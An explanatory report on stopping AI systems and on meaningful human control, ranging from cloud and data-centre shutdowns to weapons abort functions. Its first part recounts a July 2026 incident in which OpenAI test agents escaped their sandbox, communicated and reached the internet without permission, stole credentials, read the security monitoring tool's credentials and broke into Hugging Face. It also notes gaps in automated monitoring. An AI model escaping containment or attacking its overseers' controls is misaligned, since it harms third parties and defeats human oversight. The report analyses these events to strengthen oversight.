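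Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it fast enough. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to find out which building the AI agent was running in. A willing operator can switch off the backup power too, but could probably stop the right machines without blacking out the building.

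### One owner or several

Suppose a criminal pays for an ordinary account and uses a model to break into company networks. The provider's records show which account the requests come from, so it can close that account without disturbing other users. If the criminal opens new accounts, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest further measures, such as blocking internet addresses, restricting access to the model's programming interface and blocking harnesses. The provider can do most of this alone. This ends the criminal's use of the provider's model, but the criminal may switch to a competitor's model or an open-weight one, and malicious software already on the victims' machines will stay there.

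Suppose a developer is testing an agent in a "sandbox", an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and the agent gets out without the developer noticing. Its model still runs on the developer's chips, but the agent is using a server that belongs to a cloud company's customer to break into a third company.

The third company can see the intrusion but not whose model is behind it. It can lock the agent out of its own systems, but the agent can then try another target. The cloud company can close the server, but it may not know that anything is wrong. Only the developer can stop the model, and it first has to realise that the intrusion comes from its own test. If the agent had copied the model's weights to outside machines, the owners of those machines would have to act as well.

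According to Feldgoise and colleagues, anyone ordering a shutdown may need to know where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them. They also need a way to check that the measure worked. In the criminal's case, the provider can answer nearly all of this from its own records. After an escape, each company has part of the answer, and the companies may not know that they need to talk to each other.

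### How much happens in half an hour

Suppose that 1,000 agents each act once every five seconds. Together they would take 360,000 actions during a 30-minute response. An automatic stop that took ten seconds would limit them to 2,000.

Half an hour is a realistic figure. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. A response could therefore meet both targets and still take an hour, which is enough time for 720,000 actions in this example.

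Real agents may be slower. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents between 9 and 13 July 2026, an average of roughly 160 an hour. The reconstruction includes only actions that investigators could recover, and the rate was higher in the busiest hours. The number of actions is a crude measure of harm, because one command that obtains a working password can matter more than thousands that fail.

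### Stopping the July 2026 attack

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, closely resembles the escape case. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

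OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an earlier run of the same test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. In late May, an internal team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know how significant the communication was.

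Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it found the intrusion through security signals, which it sorts with a language model. On 13 July, it locked the agents out and got the cloud company Modal to shut them out of a customer's server they had been using.

Most of the agents had already stopped by then. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some external process killed them, but don't know why. This was the largest reduction in the attack, and it may have been luck, since OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack and so was presumably not responding to it deliberately.

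When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether its own data had been affected.

An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network finally led the company to act. It came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37, and agents gained further access in the meantime. On 20 July, OpenAI found that credentials its agents had acquired matched ones that Hugging Face had reported stolen. It told Hugging Face and blocked any further runs of the test.

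OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible for most of the attack and had locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. The shutdown took this long even though OpenAI owned the model, ran it internally and had good reason to hurry. OpenAI also delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

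Most of the information about the timing of OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, but their inquiry did not cover how the company investigated the attack or what it planned to fix. OpenAI also had CrowdStrike, a security company working on its behalf, validate key findings.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which examines the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but people received the June alert and decided against a stop. The new 30-minute rule, which had no equivalent for Knight Capital's technicians in 2012, addresses that problem more directly because staff must pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false.

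### Weak points of the switch

Even if a model never resists being switched off, somebody has to notice that it is doing something wrong. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten of their trials, and the monitoring caught only eight attacks every time. A fast stop would not have helped with the attacks that the monitoring missed.

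The switch itself can also be attacked. A hacker who gains control of it could shut down a service that thousands of companies rely on. An AI agent might also interfere with it. On 19 July, agents read secrets on OpenAI's network, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective because it assumes that models may attack the controls themselves. Like a machine's emergency stop, the stop for an AI model could be kept separate, on its own computers with its own credentials, out of the agents' reach. Requiring two people to approve a broad shutdown would make the switch harder to take over but slower to use.

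Other services may depend on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt business workflows overnight. It could also take tools away from people fighting an attack. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack against it, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. If the authorities had shut down commercial models that week, other victims might have needed a similar backup. No provider can switch off an open-weight model, which makes it a good backup but also a serious problem if a criminal is running it.

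Many organisations also don't know whether they could stop an agent. Kiteworks, a software company that sells data-security products, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks stands to benefit from a worrying result, and an untested method might still work. But a shutdown script needs regular testing, just as an emergency stop does.

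### Making a shutdown usable

A shutdown can proceed in steps. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill, would require certain powerful systems to support throttling and suspension as well as shutdown, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. Slowing the 1,000 agents to a tenth of their speed while staff investigated would cut the number of actions in half an hour from 360,000 to 36,000. But throttling is a poor choice when any single action could do serious damage.

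Finding the least disruptive measure also takes time, so it makes sense to settle some of these choices beforehand. A developer could decide to pause all of its risky test runs as soon as a serious alert comes in, and work out later which ones were harmless. A false alarm would then waste some computing time and delay research. If hospitals rely on a model, shutting it down over a false alarm could hurt patients, so the first step should be narrower. OpenAI's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" therefore seems easier to justify for internal tests than for a public service.

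Customers can prepare by listing which of their important processes use AI and which providers those processes depend on. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends such an inventory in ITPro, and Barlet advises finding alternative models. An alternative model is of little use if it runs in the same data centre as the original and the whole building has to shut down. Staff also need to try the alternative on real work, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. If people will take over the work instead, the company has to keep enough of them in practice, as with any human-only mode.

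A drill can test the shutdown and the fallback together. For example, a company could order the shutdown of one model at a quiet hour and measure how long the last copy takes to stop responding. Staff should search for copies missing from the inventory, like the one OpenAI found on 29 July, and record which services fail. A drill involving several companies is harder to arrange. They could start by checking whether one company's security team can reach another's on a Sunday night, since the attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend.

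Someone outside the company should check that the shutdown worked. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard may suggest a problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That access would help explain why agents misbehaved. To confirm that a model is off, a checker would also need a list of its copies, plus network and power records that might reveal a copy missing from the list. This could work for a model that stays with a few companies, but once its weights are public, nobody can compile a complete list.

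## What is meaningful human control, and does a stop-button provide it?

Meaningful human control means that people influence a system's conduct enough, and with enough understanding, to be responsible for it. A stop-button gives them some of that influence but not the understanding. For example, OpenAI could have stopped its agents before they attacked Hugging Face, but the leaders responsible didn't know how significant the warning signs were.

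### From armed drones to hospitals

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a campaign about weapons. In 2011, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this could be legal. In 2013, the UK government promised that people would always control the operation of its weapon systems. It could use such a drone without breaking this promise if "control" only meant that somebody set the limits of the mission. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

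The paper lists three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects and why the system suggests a particular object. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Some later publications give different origins. *Automated Vehicles*, by Calvert, Johnsen and George, dates the concept to 2015, when an open letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) credits two Delft philosophers in its introduction and Article 36 a few pages later. The April 2013 paper rules out any later origin, though somebody may have used the words before then.

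By May 2014, "meaningful human control" was a major theme at UN talks on autonomous weapons. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were leaving "over individual attacks" off the end of the phrase. This made it unclear whether they wanted control of the weapon, of its critical functions or of each attack.

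The shorter phrase was also easier to apply to other machines. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have used it for self-driving cars and hiring software. In medicine, a surgical robot usually copies the surgeon's movements, so there is little doubt about who controls it. It is harder to say who decides when software recommends a diagnosis or treatment. Liu and Xu apply the concept to AI in general. They would let AI decide low-risk routine matters on its own, require human supervision for moderate risks and leave the final decision to people when the risk is high.

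### Informed decisions

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea what it is aimed at. The paper uses this example to show that firing every shot is not enough for meaningful control. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see also relies on machines for all information about the target. But the pilot knows how the missile works and what is happening in the battle, and can judge whether the shot is lawful.

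Horowitz and Scharre compared the ways in which soldiers, pilots and ships' crews already use weapons. They concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and the operators have the training to control it effectively.

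How much a person needs to know depends on their part in the attack. A pilot who bombs a target can rely to some extent on the work of the people who chose it, and each person is responsible for their own decisions.

This account fits practice well because it came from practice. It is less clear about what makes a decision "informed". Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command that was displayed on their screen. They had enough information but apparently didn't take it in, so they were not much better off than the person watching the light.

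### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them from going outside to help an injured person fails the first condition, even if they know they should help. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply these conditions to people and machines together, treating the machine as part of the process by which people act.

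Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They explain it with two hypothetical questions adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Would the system detect children if they were at the target, and would it report none if there were none?

A good record does not prove that a system tracks the right thing. One well-known image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

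The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets both requirements, which leaves a "responsibility gap".

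Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Control in this sense therefore doesn't require someone to be near the machine or to act just before it does. Control can also be improved without changing the machine. If a self-driving car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city can improve tracking by giving these cars a separate lane.

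Meaningful human control doesn't make a system good, however. A commander might carry out a deliberate unlawful attack with a weapon that they know can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. On this account, the weapon is still under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and it is clear who is to blame.

### Turning the conditions into designs

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes properties that engineers can aim for. David Abbink, one of the team, explains four of them in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023).

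Designers should define the situations in which the system may act by itself, using moral as well as technical criteria. They might, for example, let software sort job applications but not reject anyone. The people and the system should have compatible models of the task, their roles and each other's limits. A person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. The system's actions should always be traceable to at least one person who is aware of their moral responsibility.

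The requirement of proportion matters most for stop-buttons. Tracing, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, requires that a person understand the system, but not that this person be able to intervene. Abbink says that a driver who has too little time to regain control from the autopilot can't be responsible for the accident.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) combines earlier work into nine principles and a general framework. The machine, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre of the framework and can affect what happens within seconds or minutes. Designers, trainers and the surroundings form the next layer. Regulators, governments and society form the outermost layer, and their influence is slower and less direct.

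Calvert also describes how control can improve over time. In a warehouse, a supervisor might learn from experience which corners the robot handles badly, and the robot might learn to slow down there. Calvert calls this "proximal updating". If the manufacturer then changes the software, or the regulator requires new training, that is "distal updating".

One of the nine principles is redundancy, which Calvert says was missing from the theory of meaningful human control. This omission would surprise an engineer, because an emergency stop is a backup for when other measures fail. Calvert built the framework from the literature rather than from trials, so there is no evidence yet that people have better control of systems designed with it.

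### Three tests of a stop-button

Suppose an attentive supervisor is watching the warehouse robot on a screen. A drum has leaked solvent across the aisle ahead of the robot, whose scanner can't tell the puddle from dry floor. The supervisor has more than ten seconds to react, sees the puddle, knows about the scanner's weakness and presses stop.

The robot and supervisor together satisfy tracking here because they stop for the puddle and would have carried on if the floor had been dry. If the supervisor also accepts responsibility for preventing such accidents, they satisfy tracing too. The button makes this possible, since without it the supervisor could not stop the robot.

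But control can fail even when the button works and there is plenty of time. If nobody has told the supervisor that the scanner misses liquids, they may assume that the robot will go round the puddle. If managers complain about every needless stop, the supervisor may wait too long. A stop-button also lets people act only on reasons to stop. When a stationary Waymo car blocked a firefighter's way, a stop-button would have been no use, because the firefighter needed the car to move.

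Suppose a driver is reading a message in a self-driving car, and the car gives two seconds' warning before it reaches a stationary lorry. Drivers in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected needed longer than that on average just to start using the controls. Many drivers would therefore hit the lorry, however much they wanted to avoid it. The car may still satisfy tracking if it brakes by itself, but then it is responding to reasons its designers built in, and the driver's controls contribute nothing.

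Tracing is less clear. The driver might know exactly what the car can't do and that other people will blame them for a crash. Like the drunk driver, they would be responsible for an earlier decision, in this case to read the message. That seems fair if the manufacturer told them to keep watching the road and the car made this reasonably easy, but unfair if the manufacturer said they could read. Calvert's version of tracing requires people who have the ability to act as well as knowledge, and a driver with two seconds to act mostly lacks that ability. So someone else, probably the manufacturer, has to be in control at that moment.

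A car's airbag can satisfy both tracking and tracing without a stop-button. It inflates within a fraction of a second, so a button for stopping it would be pointless. Its task is narrow. It should inflate in a serious crash and not when the car hits a pothole, which is also what the passengers want. The engineers know what the sensors measure, test the airbag in staged crashes and know that they will have to answer for failures.

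Designers may understand even a narrow task less well than they think. In the 1990s, passenger airbags in American cars killed some children in crashes they would otherwise have survived. One remedy was a switch that lets an adult turn off the passenger airbag before a trip, when there is time to decide.

### When a system needs a stop

The airbag example suggests that meaningful human control doesn't always require a stop-button. Campaigners and analysts disagreed about whether it does for weapons. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, said in 2014 that there must be a way to suspend or abort an attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that this standard would rule out even the sling, because nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock. In their view, people control a weapon they can't recall if they understand how it behaves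 and use it in suitable circumstances.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) discusses a modern example, the sensor-fused weapon, which searches an area for objects that match a description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. The commander chooses the area but not the target. A school bus might also match the description. But if the area is small and the search is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there.

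The comparison with a rock is weaker for a machine that operates for hours. Suppose civilians enter an area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that any enter during a one-minute search is about 0.17 percent, but during an eight-hour patrol it is about 55 percent. Even a commander who checked the area carefully at the start would know very little about who was in it by the end of the patrol. The commander would need new information and a way to act on it, and the simplest way is a stop-button.

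The need for a way to stop a system seems to depend on how quickly people's knowledge goes out of date compared with how long the system runs. This applies to civilian systems too. An AI agent that works overnight may encounter things its user didn't foresee in the evening.

Carey's work on mistaken objectives suggests that a stop button is useful even when a task seems well understood, because the designers may be wrong about it. It makes sense to leave the button out if nobody could use it in time or if stopping would be more dangerous than continuing, but not merely because the designers are confident.

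### The moral crumple zone

A stop-button can also make the person beside it look more responsible than they are. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame someone who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. According to a description of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, this can happen accidentally or on purpose.

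In March 2019, Jeremy Banner switched on his Tesla's Autopilot in Florida. About ten seconds later, the car drove under the trailer of a lorry that had pulled out from a side road, and Banner died. Abbink says that in many crashes of partly automated cars, the driver could not realistically have intervened in time. Calvert and colleagues call the current approach to these cars one-sided, because the driver is always responsible and must be ready to intervene immediately.

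Elish's examples, according to The Observer, include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although the company had turned off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving. US investigators also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers.

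The driver could have done more than Banner probably could, since watching the road was the whole job. The system's failure therefore does not make the driver blameless. Still, Uber had given one person a long, monotonous monitoring task, and decades of vigilance research suggest people do such tasks badly. A fair judgement would divide responsibility according to what each party could have done. This is difficult when the driver is an obvious person to blame and the company's decisions are spread over many people and months.

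Better information may not stop people from unfairly holding operators responsible. Abbink reports that in his group's simulation studies, people held drivers responsible even when they knew the drivers could not reasonably be blamed. A company might benefit from this tendency by adding a stop-button that nobody can use in time. The button would do little for safety, but after an accident the company could point out that the operator had not pressed it.

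Designers can reduce the risk by checking what an operator can do before making them responsible. If tests show that only one trained operator in five presses the button in time, the company should not rely on the operator as its main protection against that hazard.

### Is the concept too loose?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Eleven years later, the term still has no agreed definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, say that even supporters of meaningful human control have not settled what it requires. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found no consistent set of conditions. Tracing appeared in 17 of the publications it covered and tracking in 12.

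A vague standard can still work. Courts apply standards such as "reasonable care", which also mean different things for a surgeon and a lorry driver, and develop more exact rules from cases. Some authors have begun to make meaningful human control more exact in a similar way. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest "if-then" rules in which, according to Calvert's summary, the mission, the place and the way the system works determine what a person has to do.

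A harder problem is whose reasons the system should track. A passenger who is late may want a self-driving car to pass a cyclist closely, while the cyclist wants more room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that choosing between these reasons is a moral and political decision. They would have the car follow the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not a driver's personal interpretation of them. A stop-button settles such conflicts in favour of whoever can reach it. That is usually reasonable in an emergency, but not as a general rule.

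Researchers have also tried to measure control. Calvert describes a model for self-driving cars that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. Designers could use such scores to compare two versions of a car, but somebody still has to decide what score is good enough. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the driver will act when necessary.

It may be easier to measure tracking directly. The company could give an operator a mixture of situations, some with a good reason to stop and some without, and count how often the system stops in each kind. Anthropic's figures allow a crude version of this test. Testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and ordinary users reject about 3 percent of all permission requests. The two groups differ, but the comparison suggests that refusal depends only weakly on whether the command is dangerous.

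Another objection is that designers far from the events can claim to be in control. If the reasons of programmers, legislators and society all count, a company could say that almost any product is under meaningful human control because people designed it. Article 36 had already rejected a similar claim in 2013, saying that setting some parameters of a weapon's mission is clearly not enough.

Tracing offers a partial answer, because it requires particular people who understand the system and accept responsibility for it. Abbink accepts that these may be groups or organisations, since many people work on software. But he says nobody should present the system to users as under meaningful control if those involved aren't aware of their responsibility.

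Missy Cummings thinks that meaningful human control requires too much of people. She argues that people make mistakes when they work with automation, and that regulators should certify machines for tasks they do better than humans. Calvert replies that certification is a form of human control, because the certifier is one of the people in the chain. But if every alternative counts as meaningful human control, the concept no longer rules much out.

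A regulator could make the claim easier to check by asking a company, before release, to name the people who satisfy tracing. It could then ask each of them separately what the system can't do, who would notice a failure and who could stop it in time. If the designers and the operator name each other, the company has a responsibility gap, even with a stop-button.

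## How do human control modes and abort functions work in weapons?

A military chain of command usually makes clear who is responsible for an attack, but it is harder to tell how long that person can still change the outcome. People can normally keep a weapon from firing. Many weapons stop accepting commands once fired, and people can stop a fired weapon only if it still accepts them.

### One engagement, step by step

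An engagement is a single attack on a single target. The table follows one in which a warship fires an interceptor missile at an object flying towards it.

| Step | What the system does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks up an object on radar and starts a track | Choose where to search |
| Identify | Compares speed, height, course and radio replies with known types | Correct the label |
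| Decide | Ranks the threats and proposes or selects a target | Approve or veto |
| Fire | Launches the interceptor | Hold fire, until launch |
| Guide | Steers the interceptor to the target | Abort, if the interceptor can still be influenced |
| Assess | Checks whether it destroyed the target | Approve or veto another shot |

Identification relies partly on a radio exchange called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The ship sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, but it may also be civilian or have a broken transponder.

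Commanders decide in advance how certain their crews must be before firing. Under the American order "weapons tight", crews may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. An aircraft with a broken transponder is much safer under the first order than the second, even with the same operator.

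US air-defence doctrine also distinguishes "cease fire" from "hold fire". After "cease fire", crews stop shooting, but missiles already in flight may continue to the target. "Hold fire" is the emergency command, and it requires crews to stop those missiles too if technically possible.

Whether a crew can call off a weapon after firing it depends on how the weapon is guided. Some interceptors home in on radar energy that the ship reflects off the target, so the crew can make them miss by switching off the beam. A crew guiding a bomb with a laser can move the spot to open ground. Nobody can call off a shell, or a missile that uses its own seeker and has no radio link.

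### From manual to automatic

Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic and an automatic engagement mode. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator must order each shot. In the automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless an operator intervenes. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic therefore moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop, but only for the decision to fire, because the computer classifies the target in both modes.

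Aegis, the combat system on many American and allied warships, has modes ranging from manual to fully automatic, though published accounts disagree about the names of those in between. The crew can also give the computer rules, called "doctrine statements", for how to treat objects with a certain speed, height and course. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at anything that matches an active rule. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes a keyed switch that blocks Aegis from launching missiles in any mode. The switch resembles the independent emergency stop on a machine, but it can't recall a missile that has already launched.

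Phalanx, a ship's last defence, is a radar-guided gun that can search, track, fire and check the result by itself. In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips, called chaff, to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode. It fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri. The crew could have turned the gun off, but a burst lasts only a few seconds.

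Automatic modes still require human judgement, but earlier. Whoever writes an Aegis rule has time to think but can't see the aircraft, so they have to foresee which harmless ones might match the rule.

### Calling off a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving into a target. Many send video to an operator, who picks the target and can abort the dive. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, advertises this as a "wave-off", after which the munition keeps flying and the operator can choose another target. The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, searches for radar transmitters and attacks them without an operator choosing each one.

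An abort works only until the munition gets within a certain distance of the target. If the munition dives at 40 metres per second, and the video delay, the operator's reaction and the pull-out take one second each, that distance is 120 metres. An abort cannot protect someone who walks out of a door after the munition passes that point, even if the radio link is perfect and the operator is watching closely.

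The operator also needs somewhere to send the munition after an abort. Its warhead is still live and its battery will run out, so the operator may have to crash it in an empty field.

### How many seconds are left?

A missile detected 20 kilometres away arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, and in 20 seconds at 1,000 metres per second. A person gets only part of that time, because the ship has to identify the missile first and the interceptor has to reach it while it is still a safe distance from the ship.

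The time left for a decision is (R − r)/v − r/u, minus the time needed for identification, where R is the detection distance, r the distance from the ship at which the interceptor should hit the missile, v the missile's speed and u the interceptor's average speed. The table uses assumed values of 1,000 metres per second for u, 5 kilometres for r and 10 seconds for identification.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
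|---|---|---|
| From 20 km to the ship | 67 s | 20 s |
| From 20 km to the intercept at 5 km | 50 s | 15 s |
| Identification | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Left for a human decision | 35 s | 0 s |

Thirty-five seconds is enough for a prepared crew to approve a shot. If they want time to check the result and fire again, they have to launch the first interceptor earlier, which leaves about 25 seconds to approve it if the check takes three seconds. If four missiles arrive together, one officer approving every shot has about nine seconds to approve a single shot at each. Against the faster missile, a person can't usefully approve anything after identification, so the decision has to come earlier, when somebody switches on the automatic mode.

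Detecting the missile sooner would help, but the Earth's curvature limits how soon a ship can do it. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from no more than about 28 kilometres away. More power doesn't extend that range, but a radar on an aircraft can detect the missile from further away.

The Phalanx gun is a warship's last line of defence against missiles, so it has the least time to respond. In January 2024, US officials told CNN that a cruise missile launched by Yemen's Houthi movement had come within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers a mile in a little over five seconds.

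### USS Vincennes: people misread correct data

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner. The captain believed it was an F-14 fighter attacking his ship. All 290 people on board died.

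The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported it descending towards the ship, and one had associated it with a military code, which probably came from another aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to distort the data without realising it. The ship's large displays didn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it as a number on a smaller screen.

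The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first regarded the aircraft as a possible threat. That is more than six times the 35 seconds in the example above, but he was also directing a surface battle. The aircraft had not answered radio warnings. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

People were fully in the loop on the Vincennes, and a person approved the attack that killed the passengers. An automatic mode might not have saved them, because it would have applied rules that somebody on the same ship had written, perhaps with the same fear of an F-14 in mind. A person assigned to check the altitude and the code independently, before the captain heard a summary of them, might have helped.

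### Patriot in 2003: people trusted a wrong label

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado returning to Kuwait for a radar-homing missile. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment. The Patriot crew believed the missile was heading for them and fired.

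The British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for this type of missile were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and Patriot would probably have reclassified it.

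On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the officer in charge only ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. This looks like mode confusion as well as automation bias, because the officer was preparing to decide whether to fire when the system no longer needed her approval.

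The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that the batteries had faced nine ballistic missile attacks while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With so few real missiles, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. If it mistook one mission in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. At one in 1,000, it would produce 41, more than four-fifths of all alarms. The true rate is unknown, and several batteries could see the same aircraft, which gave more chances for a mistake. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions.

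Patriot's designers had prepared for a heavy attack by Soviet aircraft and missiles, in which most objects approaching a battery would have been hostile and trusting the system would have made more sense. In Iraq, a crew that knew how rare real attacks were would have had good reason to doubt a single alarm, but would have been reluctant to do so when a missile appeared to be a minute away.

Human approval protects against a machine's mistake only if the person has some independent information. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no working voice or data link to its headquarters, which might have had a better picture of the friendly aircraft in the area. The operators could refuse to fire, but nearly all the information they had for that decision came from the machine they were supposed to check.

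### What jamming does to a remote veto

Approving or aborting an attack from a distance requires a radio link, and the enemy will try to jam it. Radio power falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal is (10,000/500)² = 400 times as strong. The link is therefore most likely to fail near the target, where the operator would most want to check the target one last time.

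A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack can't do so once its link fails, but one that attacks unless vetoed will go ahead. Jamming satellite navigation may also leave the drone unable to determine whether it is over the area its operator intended.

In Ukraine, both sides have responded to jamming partly by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Nobody can jam the cable from a distance, so the operator can watch the attack and abort it at any point until impact, unless the cable breaks. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

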